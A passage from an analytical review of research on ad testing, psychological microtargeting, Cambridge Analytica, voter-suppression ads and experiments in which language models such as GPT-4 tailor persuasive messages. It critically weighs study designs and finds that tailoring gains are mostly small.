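Hewitt and colleagues got a more precise picture from the archive of campaign experiments. The campaigns were all Democratic or left-leaning and had hired Swayable, a company that tests ads in online surveys, to compare their videos before airing them. The researchers had every such test from 2018 and 2020, including the failures. Four of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academic authors analysed the data independently and had permission to publish whatever they found.

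The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The spread was again small in absolute terms, but it was on average about half the size of the effect, so ads were commonly 50% more or less effective than average.

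Campaign staff could not easily have guessed which ads would work best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants label the ads for features that academics or consultants consider important, such as a positive tone, an appeal to anger, or an ordinary person as the speaker, and then checked whether each feature predicted a larger effect in each type of election. Only one of the 39 checks produced a consistent and statistically significant result. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for vote choice. If theory can't predict which ads work better on average, it is unlikely to predict well which ones work better on conservatives or extraverts. Tappin and colleagues may have had more success because they relied on test results rather than a theory of who likes what.

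Testing several ads can make a campaign much more persuasive even when everyone gets the same ad. If the ads' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half the size of the average, the best of ten ads will be nearly 80% more persuasive than the average ad. The gain in practice is somewhat lower because real tests are imprecise and sometimes pick the wrong ad.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated ad testing for a typical US Senate campaign, assuming that each new ad costs $15,000 to make and each test participant costs $2.50. They used an estimate from earlier research that television ads win one vote for every $200 spent. Without testing, a campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes, and testing would add about 1,600. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes, and testing would add about 15,200, or 61%. These gains account for the cost of the tests. The simulated campaigns did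 best when they spent 10% to 13% of their budget on testing.

For a well-funded campaign, then, finding one good ad can bring a relative gain about as large as the 70% that Tappin and colleagues found for tailoring. The two gains can add up, since the 70% is measured against the best single ad. But a campaign can find that ad without collecting any data about its voters or controlling which voter sees which ad. A campaign that wants to tailor with a model like Tappin's has to pay for the same tests anyway, because it needs their results to train the model.

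### Why a 70% advantage and small, even effects can both be true

The table combines the results to show how large the advantage might be in percentage points. It multiplies the average effects in Hewitt and colleagues' archive by the ratios from Tappin and colleagues' single-issue study, in which the best single ad had about 1.76 times the effect of a random one and the tailored ads had 3 times the effect.

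| Effect on vote choice, in points | Average ad | Best single ad | Tailored choice of ad | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 races | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 2020 races below the presidency | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 2020 presidential race | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Only the first column contains measurements. The others assume that candidate ads behave like ads about an immigration bill or a basic income, which probably overstates the benefit of tailoring. With the ratio from the second study by Tappin and colleagues, the last column would be zero. Even under this assumption, the gains are one to three points, measured right after people watched the ad. A large relative advantage for tailoring is therefore compatible with the finding that ads have small effects on everyone.

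The studies also looked at different kinds of variation. Coppock and colleagues tested whether effects differed by party, state, timing and type of ad but, as they acknowledge, did not measure personality or moral values. The subject of the ads seems a more likely reason for the different conclusions than this omission, since Tappin and colleagues found their advantage using party alone. In 2016 nearly every American already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which left little room for different reactions to ads praising or attacking them. Fewer people know the details of an immigration bill, so it may matter more which argument they hear. Hewitt and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since effects were larger and varied more in the 2018 races than in the 2020 presidential race.

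Jacobs-Harukawa's result for ads about Joe Biden, another familiar candidate, also fits, since better matching helped only among unaligned voters who had not yet voted. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* concludes from the earlier research that microtargeted messages are rarely more effective than the single most persuasive message. That fairly describes the second study by Tappin and colleagues, but not the first. Chloe Wittenberg, another of the researchers, told MIT News that it is important to understand when microtargeting works as well as whether it does.

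### What surveys with forced exposure cannot show

In all these ad experiments, people saw the ad as part of a survey. In the 2016 study by Coppock and colleagues, 92% to 95% of those shown a campaign ad remembered seeing one. Few real ads get that much attention, so survey effects are likely to be larger than effects in a real campaign. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues based their simulations on the $200-per-vote estimate rather than on the survey effects.

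To use the surveys, they had to assume that the effects of all ads shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, which, as far as they know, nobody has tested. The assumption could fail if, for example, some ads persuade strongly at first but wear off quickly, while others have a smaller effect that lasts. A campaign that picked ads by their immediate effects would then choose the wrong ones, and a tailoring model trained on such tests would make the same mistake for each group of voters. Reassuringly, when Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

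Surveys also measure the effect of one ad at a time, while a real campaign may reach the same person dozens of times and face an opponent doing the same. Coppock and colleagues estimated the effect of one additional ad in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired. If each further ad adds about as much as the last, small effects could add up to enough to decide a close election. They found no sign that ads worked less well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, but they did not measure the effect of a whole campaign.

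Two other differences between surveys and campaigns affect tailoring specifically, in opposite directions. Survey researchers can match ads to what participants have just said about themselves. A campaign often has to rely on much less accurate data from brokers, so it loses part of the advantage measured in surveys.

On the other hand, tailoring may help an ad get noticed. A shopkeeper scrolling through a phone might stop at a picture of a busy high street but ignore the tram campaign's best general ad, however persuasive it would have been. A survey that makes everyone watch to the end can't measure this benefit, but field tests on Facebook can, by counting clicks.

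## Field evidence on targeted advertising

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field tests of personality-based Facebook ads, which together reached over 3.5 million people. These tests are the main evidence that such ads work outside the laboratory.

### Likes as a stand-in for personality

Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database called myPersonality, which held the likes of millions of users and their answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. For each like, they calculated the average personality scores of the users who had given it, then picked likes with very high or very low averages. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Liking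 "Philosophy" was associated with high openness, and liking the game "Farm Town" with low openness. An advertiser who targets fans of "Stargate" therefore reaches an audience that is more introverted than average, though many of them will not be introverts.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, but used openness instead of extraversion. The table shows the number of purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

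| Product and audience | Matched ads | Mismatched ads |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Across both audiences, the beauty retailer's matched ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women and its mismatched ads to 9.8. The often-quoted figure of 50% more purchases comes from this difference, which amounts to one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. Matching had no effect on the click rate, which was 0.33% either way.

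In the crossword campaign, 1.52% of people clicked on matched ads and 1.11% on mismatched ones. The install rates were 0.66% with matched ads and 0.51% with mismatched ones. With a matched ad, the odds of a click were 1.38 times as high and the odds of an install were 1.31 times as high.

The third campaign was closer to what an ordinary advertiser might do. A games company was already targeting people who liked games similar to its own, and this audience turned out to be introverted. Matz and colleagues kept the audience and replaced the company's excitable text ("Ready? FIRE!") with calmer text about winding down after a hard day. Clicks rose from 0.56% to 0.73% and installs from 0.32% to 0.37%, or one more install for every 2,000 people. The cost of an install fell from $3.21 to $2.91. The calmer text may simply have been a better ad, though the researchers report further analysis suggesting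 this was not the whole explanation.

### Against the best single ad, little remains

The first two campaigns compared matched ads with mismatched ones, which can exaggerate the value of tailoring. But both audiences saw both kinds of ad, so the same counts also give a rough estimate of what one kind shown to both audiences would have achieved.

If the beauty retailer had shown its introvert ads to everyone, it would have made about 13.6 sales per 100,000 women. Tailoring the ads to personality produced 15.1, which is 11% more. All of that gain came from the extraverts, among whom one group made 117 purchases and a slightly smaller group made 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring produced no gain for the crossword app. The ads written for people low in openness did better than the others with both audiences, so the company could have shown only those ads to everyone.

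This calculation is slightly biased against tailoring because it uses hindsight to pick the winning ads. Matz and colleagues also argue that their results are conservative, because they judged each person by a single like rather than a more informative full history. However, they chose likes from the extremes of each trait, and most customers are somewhere in the middle, where the version they see matters less.

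### Who saw which ad

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). Facebook's system, rather than chance, decided which members of each audience saw which ad, a problem known as divergent delivery. The viewers of the matched and mismatched ads may therefore have differed in ways that affect buying.

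A small difference in who sees two ads can make one look more persuasive than the other. Suppose a fifth of an audience are keen online shoppers who buy at a rate of 50 per 100,000, and everyone else buys at a rate of 5 per 100,000. If an ad is shown to a cross-section of this audience, 14 in every 100,000 viewers will buy. If the delivery system shows a second ad to a group that is 30% keen shoppers, the rate will be 18.5. The second ad will look about a third more persuasive even if the wording made no difference to anyone.

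Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns partly supports this. If the introvert ads reached more shoppers in both audiences, the advantage would largely cancel out, because those ads were matched for introverts and mismatched for extraverts. The optimization would produce a false matching effect only if it found better customers for the introvert ads among introverts and for the extravert ads among extraverts.

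That could happen, since the system learns from the responses to each ad. It could also hide a real effect, for instance by showing the extravert ads to the most outgoing people in the introvert audience. The researchers' results held up when they controlled for age, but this can't rule out differences in shopping habits or other things they didn't measure. Delivery in the crossword campaign was uneven, with one version reaching 8,926 people and another 29,277. The objection applies fully to the third campaign because it had only one audience, so differences in who saw each ad could not cancel out across audiences.

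The problem goes well beyond this study. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2025) warns that marketing researchers increasingly rely on the platforms' tools for comparing ads, although these tools lack true random assignment.

Meta also offers "lift" tests, which compare users who are eligible to see an ad with a control group who get no ad (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*). A lift test can show whether a campaign increased sales. But if two campaigns each have a lift test and one does better, the reason may still be that Meta's system showed its ads to more receptive people.

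### Swapping the ads at random

One way around the problem is to take the choice of ad away from the platform. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension began replacing some randomly chosen users' ads with the same number of ads that Facebook had picked for other people. In the control group, it replaced each ad with itself, so that any technical side effects were the same in both groups.

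Clicks on ads fell by 0.25 standard deviations. In the longer run, these users also spent 13% less time on Facebook. This is good evidence that existing systems match ads to people well enough to affect their behaviour.

The experiment does not separate targeting from tailoring, because the advertiser behind a swapped ad was trying to reach someone else and may also have worded the ad for that person. Most of the effect probably comes from which product is advertised, since a person without a dog will ignore a dog food ad however it is worded. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also studied clicks, and a click on a well-chosen ad may only mean that the person already wanted the product.

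Data about what people do elsewhere on the internet is valuable for the same reason. In an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, the typical cost of winning an extra customer rose by roughly a third when the same ads ran without using this data to find likely buyers.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica promised to influence elections with psychological targeting, which Matz and colleagues had tried to use to sell cosmetics. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities, and many people believed him. Official investigations later indicated that what the company had was less impressive than he claimed.

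The US Federal Trade Commission, which ruled against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, described how the company got its data. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, ran a Facebook app with a survey that about 250,000 to 270,000 Americans filled in. The app also collected data from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to it. Kogan used the survey answers to train a model that predicted personality from Facebook likes, and the company then matched the predicted scores to US voter records.

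In October 2020, the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, sent a parliamentary committee a letter reporting on the computers and servers seized from Cambridge Analytica. The company and its parent, SCL, had bought large amounts of commercially available data, mostly about American voters, and combined it with the Facebook data. They had built their models mainly with off-the-shelf tools. Cambridge Analytica had boasted of having 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the Commissioner thought may have been an exaggeration.

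The models had some success predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them. The Commissioner concluded that they were probably much less accurate for new people. Internal messages showed that some staff also had doubts, and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and its actual work.

In the letter, the Commissioner also found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Many people believe otherwise, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes the company as involved in the Vote Leave campaign.

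None of this shows whether Cambridge Analytica's ads changed any votes. The regulators investigated and established the misuse of personal data, but they did not try to measure persuasion. That would have required withholding the ads from a random group of voters and comparing the results, and no such test has come to light. A British parliamentary committee said that relentless targeting of people's fears contributes to a "democratic crisis", but that is a judgment about what campaigns ought to be allowed to do, and it does not depend on whether the company's ads worked.

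The Cambridge Analytica case is therefore weak evidence about whether psychological targeting wins elections. The company had poor models and made bold sales claims, so its record can't show that targeting works or that better models would fail. A campaign that bought its services in 2016 was getting unreliable guesses about personality, and a language model could easily improve on those without becoming very persuasive.

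### What campaigns achieve when researchers withhold the ads

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, on whether American campaigns change how people vote. Their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

They found two kinds of exception. Months before an election, campaigns had a persuasive effect that researchers could detect if they measured it straight away, but it then faded. Campaigns also appeared to persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters. The second exception suggests that targeting can matter when a campaign has something worth telling the people it finds. However, most of the experiments tested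 doorstep visits, phone calls and post, so they are weaker evidence about online ads.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran a large field experiment on how online ads affect turnout. During the 2020 presidential race, a campaign against Donald Trump spent $8.9 million on social media ads over eight months. It selected 2 million voters in five battleground states whom it considered persuadable and who did not follow politics closely, and withheld the ads from a random subset of them.

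On average, the ads did not detectably change turnout, but they seem to have affected the two sides differently. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Neither change is large compared with its margin of error, and the 0.7-point difference between them only just reached statistical significance. Even if the rise among Biden leaners is real, it amounts to one extra voter for every 250 of them after eight months of advertising. Because ballots are secret, the researchers could not tell whether the ads also changed whom people voted for.

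A third kind of trial removes ads that people would otherwise have seen. In the six weeks before the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta hid political ads from randomly chosen users, in samples of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or donations.

Data on who saw the ads help explain this. On Facebook, Democratic presidential ads went mainly to Democrats and Republican ones mainly to Republicans, and many of the ads asked for money. Campaigns choose much of this targeting themselves, but the platform adds to it. In earlier tests, Facebook delivered political messages mostly to people it predicted would already agree with them, even when the advertiser had asked for a politically mixed audience. Much of the money spent on targeted political advertising therefore goes toward reaching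 supporters, and tailoring cannot win votes that a campaign already has.

Hiding all political ads also removes both sides' messages. If each side's ads help it a little, their effects may partly cancel out, so that the trial shows no effect. A campaign that stopped advertising while its opponent carried on might lose more than this result suggests.

The trials are consistent with effects of a few tenths of a percentage point on turnout, and with somewhat larger effects on opinion that fade before election day. These effects are much smaller than the one or two points measured in surveys taken right after people watch an ad. Effects this small also limit what tailoring can achieve. If a campaign's ads raised turnout by 0.4 points and AI tailoring made them 70% more effective, turnout would rise by a further 0.28 points.

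### Ads that told people not to vote

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much larger effect for ads that tried to discourage people from voting in the 2016 US election. The best-known examples came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation. One of its Facebook ads, posted in the name of a Black American group, called for a boycott of the election. To reach Black voters, the agency picked ready-made interest categories such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history".

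About 13,500 people, broadly representative of American adults, installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the election. The researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression ads, all from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the authorities. Some of these ads called for a boycott or gave false information about voting. Others promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate the viewer was likely to support. This is a rather broad definition of suppression, since ordinary campaigns also do both of these things.

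Non-white people saw more of the ads than white people did, especially in battleground states and in counties where minorities made up over half of the adults. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and party, and it did not appear for other political ads.

A data firm then matched the participants to official voting records. Kim and colleagues compared people who had seen suppression ads with people who had not, weighting the unexposed group to resemble the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including party, income and past voting. Turnout was 67.75% among the unexposed and 65.89% among the exposed, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. Among non-white voters in the minority counties of battleground states, the gap was 17.3 points.

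### Did the ads keep people at home?

The delivery pattern is well documented, and it is disturbing whatever effect the ads had. The claim about turnout is harder to accept because nobody assigned the ads at random.

Advertisers and platforms use people's own behaviour to choose who sees an ad, which weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that exposure is free of self-selection because people do not choose which ads they see. Somebody who has shown an interest in Malcolm X, or who spends four hours a day on Facebook, is more likely to see such an ad and may also be more or less likely to vote. A campaign that wants to discourage people will look for those whose support is already shaky. The 35 characteristics account for some of this, and including past voting helps a lot, but no list covers all the data an ad platform has.

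The researchers tested for such problems by checking whether exposure in 2016 was associated with lower turnout in 2012, which the ads could not have caused, and found no sign of it. They also estimated that a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain the whole gap. These checks make a real effect more believable than the correlation alone would.

Other comparisons support the main finding less strongly. People who saw suppression ads voted less than people who saw only other political ads, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political ads. If the ads kept voters at home, one would expect a clear gap here. Smaller groups give noisier results, so this does not refute the main finding, but it means the finding depends on one choice of comparison group.

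The voting data are also less reliable than they seem, because the researchers used a statistical model to fill in missing cases. The matched records could confirm that someone had voted but could not reliably identify non-voters.

The largest estimates are also hard to believe, and the researchers themselves say those for some subgroups are imprecise. A 17-point drop would be bigger than the gap in turnout between white and non-white Americans in 2016, which was about 12 points. It would also be some forty times the effect that Aggarwal and colleagues found for eight months of advertising, in a trial that did assign ads at random. Discouraging people from voting may be easier than persuading them to vote, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

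The study's figure of 4.7 million lost votes seems to assume that every American adult saw the ads, since it equals 1.9% of the roughly 250 million Americans of voting age in 2016. If only a third saw them, a gap of this size would mean about 1.6 million lost votes, and only if the ads caused the whole gap.

Earlier research on the Russian operation mostly found little effect. Kim and colleagues cite two studies of its Twitter accounts, by Bail and colleagues and by Eady and colleagues, that found no clear change in political attitudes or voting. Those accounts posted unpaid messages, which mainly reached people who had chosen to follow them or were already partisan, so the results may not apply to paid ads aimed at selected voters. A small effect on turnout remains plausible, but an observational study cannot settle its size, and a trial that could would be unethical because it would mean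 trying to stop people from voting.

### Harm from the choice of audience

The suppression ads hardly depended on individual tailoring. Everyone who saw the boycott ad read the same words, and a crude list of interests was enough to find them. In another case from 2016, a Florida man posing as the Clinton campaign targeted non-white voters with the false message that they could avoid the queue and vote from home. A federal court convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 for insufficient evidence that he had joined a conspiracy. Tailoring his message to each reader's personality would probably have added little, because the same false instruction could mislead anyone who believed it.

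These ads were useful to their sponsors because the sponsors could choose who saw them. An ad telling people to stay home lowers turnout on whichever side sees it, so a sponsor who broadcast it to the whole country would lose supporters' votes along with opponents'. Targeting limits the drop in turnout to one group. It also keeps the ad away from people who might expose it, such as journalists, election officials and the campaign it impersonates.

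Commercial advertisers can also do harm by choosing who sees an ad, without changing the ad itself. Matz and colleagues give the example of a casino that targets people whose personality makes them prone to problem gambling. The casino could show them the same ad everyone else sees. An experiment that held the audience fixed and varied only the wording might find no effect of tailoring, even though the casino had reached the people it could hurt most.

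## Experiments with single messages tailored by language models

Several experiments have tested whether people find a message more persuasive when a language model has tailored it to them. The results seem to conflict, largely because some researchers compared the tailored message with a mismatched one and others with a generic one. Most of the experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the results show what those older models could do.

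### Matched against mismatched messages

Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 Facebook field tests, has since studied AI-written ads with Teeny and other colleagues. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), they gave GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT short instructions, such as to write an iPhone ad for someone "reserved and quiet". They ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total.

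In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads written for opposite ends of a personality trait and marked which they found more effective. For every standard deviation that people scored higher on extraversion, they leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the ad for extraverts. The effect was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, but it was not significant for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the three significant effects fell to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads, or that it had tailored them to personality, made no significant difference.

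The results were weaker when Matz and colleagues asked about money. In one experiment, people who scored a standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay $33 more for an iPhone after reading the extravert ad. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. They too rated matched messages higher, but matching did not significantly affect what they would pay or donate.

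*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar comparison for British political ads. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky first had people rate ten real Facebook ads, some suited to readers high in openness and others to readers low in it. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite existing ads for each kind of reader and showed each model's versions to about 800 people. On a five-point scale, ratings of the real ads fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for every standard deviation of distance between the reader's openness and the ad's. The drop was 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 points for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

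So AI tailoring mattered less than half as much as the differences among existing human-written ads, probably partly because the real ads promoted different things, whereas the models only rephrased a given ad. GPT-3 also barely followed its instructions. On an automated measure of openness, its two sets of versions differed by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's.

Both teams mostly measured how persuasive people *thought* a message was. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky defend this by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated loosely with attitudes or intentions (a correlation of 0.41).

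Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone. People high in openness rated the ad written for them 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. The ad for people high in neuroticism did no better with them than with others. These comparisons are between different readers of the same ad, and people who are open to new experiences may simply like new phones more, whatever the ad says.

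### Warning people about tailoring

If matched ads have an advantage, telling people about the tailoring might remove it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, all recruited for especially high or low openness. Each participant saw 15 real Facebook ads, of which five were mismatched, five were matched, and five were matched but covered by a pop-up warning about microtargeting until the participant closed it. A language model had scored the ads for openness, but people had written them.

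Matched ads without a warning scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than mismatched ones on a five-point scale. The warning lowered ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, and the drop was statistically significant in only one study. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad would suit them.

They also conclude that the warnings had practically no effect, which goes a little too far, because the warnings may have reduced the advantage even though they did not eliminate it. They counted changes of up to 0.126 points as negligible, but that is more than half of the advantage they were trying to remove. In the third study, the best estimate is that the warning removed over a third of the advantage, and the margin of error extends to about two-thirds.

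### Why beating a mismatched message is not enough

In both *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* and the study by Carrella and colleagues, the comparison ads suited the opposite kind of reader and were not meant for everyone. The first paper describes them as "nonpersonalized", and Carrella and colleagues call them "non-targeted".

Hackenburg and Margetts's results on single issues show how misleading this can be. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words for their 8,587 participants, using traits such as age, gender, race and party. The table gives the percentage-point gain in agreement compared with seeing no message.

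| Issue | Tailored to real traits | Tailored to false traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On NATO, GPT-4's generic message was about 50% more persuasive than its correctly tailored one, a statistically significant difference. The correctly tailored message was nearly six times as persuasive as the one tailored to false traits (P < 0.001). Tailoring therefore reduced persuasiveness in both cases, and false traits reduced it far more. If the researchers had tested only NATO and left out the generic message, the result would have looked like strong evidence for microtargeting.

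On digital privacy, the messages had the same effect whether GPT-4 was given the reader's real traits or false ones. We can learn little from the results on renewable energy, because most participants already supported the position and no message changed their views much.

Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments cannot separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. Another problem is that extraverts can like the extravert ad more than introverts do even if it is also the introverts' favourite.

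Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found several cases like this in China, using an older version of GPT-4. In their last experiment, 210 people compared pairs of messages about five products or causes. Personality affected people's preferences in 16 of 18 tests, but in 13 of the 18, participants as a whole also preferred one version.

The clearest case was a music festival, where the average participant preferred the extravert ad by about 0.7 standard deviations. Even the largest matching effect in the experiment would not have made introverts, on average, prefer the introvert ad. The festival's organisers should therefore send the extravert ad to everyone. People of all kinds also preferred the disaster relief appeals written for agreeable readers.

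### Tailored against generic messages

In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, generic messages outperformed tailored ones by an average of 1.4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). If the two were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time. The P-value was 0.152 for tailored versus mismatched messages and 0.016 for generic versus mismatched.

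The result isn't statistically significant, but a range calculated from the P-value suggests that the true effect of tailoring is probably between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of just under one point. A gain of one point would make a tailored message about 16% more persuasive than the generic one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from demographic tailoring by GPT-4, at least on these issues and with participants who leaned liberal.

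Giving GPT-4 more data didn't clearly help. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes did not do significantly better than messages based on one. No single attribute, such as party or religion, worked significantly better than the others. The only significant difference was that people aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did.

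Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to reduce each group to a stereotype, so that all Democrats, for example, got an argument meant for the average Democrat. Readers noticed the tailoring only slightly. Those who got a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. They were also 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

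The experiments of Xu and colleagues suggest a further reason: tailoring can displace the strongest arguments. When they asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch to artistic people, it praised the watch as a "timepiece of art" and said little about what it could do. The version for down-to-earth people mentioned health data, calls and payments, and the audience as a whole preferred it. Matching effects became much more consistent once the researchers told the model to include the same features in every version. A generic message doesn't have this problem, because the model can lead with whatever appeals to most people.

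### Conversation and personal data in the same experiment

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also compares tailored and generic messages by GPT-4. Lisa Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how far teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom. In both, GPT-4 argued against the participant's opinion. If a participant in the second experiment had no opinion, GPT-4 argued for a randomly chosen side.

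Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on their background and views. Two further groups exchanged six rounds of messages with GPT-4. In one group, the model had the participant's personal details and argued its case directly. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change.

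The researchers had expected the motivational interview to work best, followed by the direct conversation, the tailored message and the generic message. Instead, the other three worked about equally well, and the interview was often the weakest. On immigration, it had no significant effect. The direct conversation combined personal data with interaction, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but together they brought no clear gain over a generic message that took a minute to read.

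The design could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, and the messages moved people by 2.5 to 4 points by the paper's own conversion. Tailoring would have had to make a message roughly 50% more persuasive for the experiments to reliably detect its effect. The results are evidence against an advantage as large as the 70% that Tappin and colleagues found for choosing among tested ads, but they don't rule out one of 20% or 30%.

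These experiments may also have tested a mild form of tailoring. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the main argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the argument. This keeps the comparison clean, but a skilled campaigner who knew the reader might have picked a different argument.

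### A trip to Rome and a pair of sneakers

The last experiment by Matz and colleagues is the best evidence in favour of tailoring to personality, because it compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire months earlier and found the trait on which each person was most unusual. ChatGPT then wrote each person two ads tailored to that trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. Everyone also saw a generic ad for each product.

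In people's first ratings, the tailored Rome ads scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point scale. People who saw a tailored ad first said they would spend $117 more on the trip, though the margin of error is very wide, from about $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's own ratings of the two ads, the gains were about half as large, at 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, all the differences favoured tailoring, but none was statistically significant.

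Matz and colleagues suggest that a city break leaves more room for tailoring than a pair of shoes, because an ad can feature nightlife for one reader and ancient ruins for another. They also point out that people may care more about how well something suits them when it is expensive.

It isn't certain that the personality match made the Rome ads better, though. In the paper's examples, the tailored ads are longer than the generic one, which reads like a brochure and ends with three hashtags. Asking ChatGPT to write for a particular person may simply have produced a livelier ad. The researchers could have checked this by also showing people ads written for someone else. If those had done as well as the matched ads, the improvement would not have come from matching personality. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment included that check, but it used demographic traits.

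A campaign would also struggle to get such good data. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with a retest months later, far above what models achieve when they infer personality from likes or posts. More data would also have been hard to use. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for openness, one for extraversion and one for conscientiousness, instead of an ad for a person with all three traits.

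### Appeals for donations

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behaviour rather than opinions by asking people for money. They ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, using GPT-4.5, a newer model than the other tailoring experiments used. Each participant saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. The model wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one fitted the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one fitted a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

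In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, they raised significantly more, averaging 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%. The relative gain was 23%, but the difference in money was about a quarter of a cent.

The second result combines posts by the model with posts by people. The model's posts were the same as in the first experiment, but the human writers were different. In the first experiment they were students and graduates with training in behavioural science, who wrote for all kinds of people. In the second they were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for the most effective posts. The benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the gain can't be credited to either the model or the human writers in particular.

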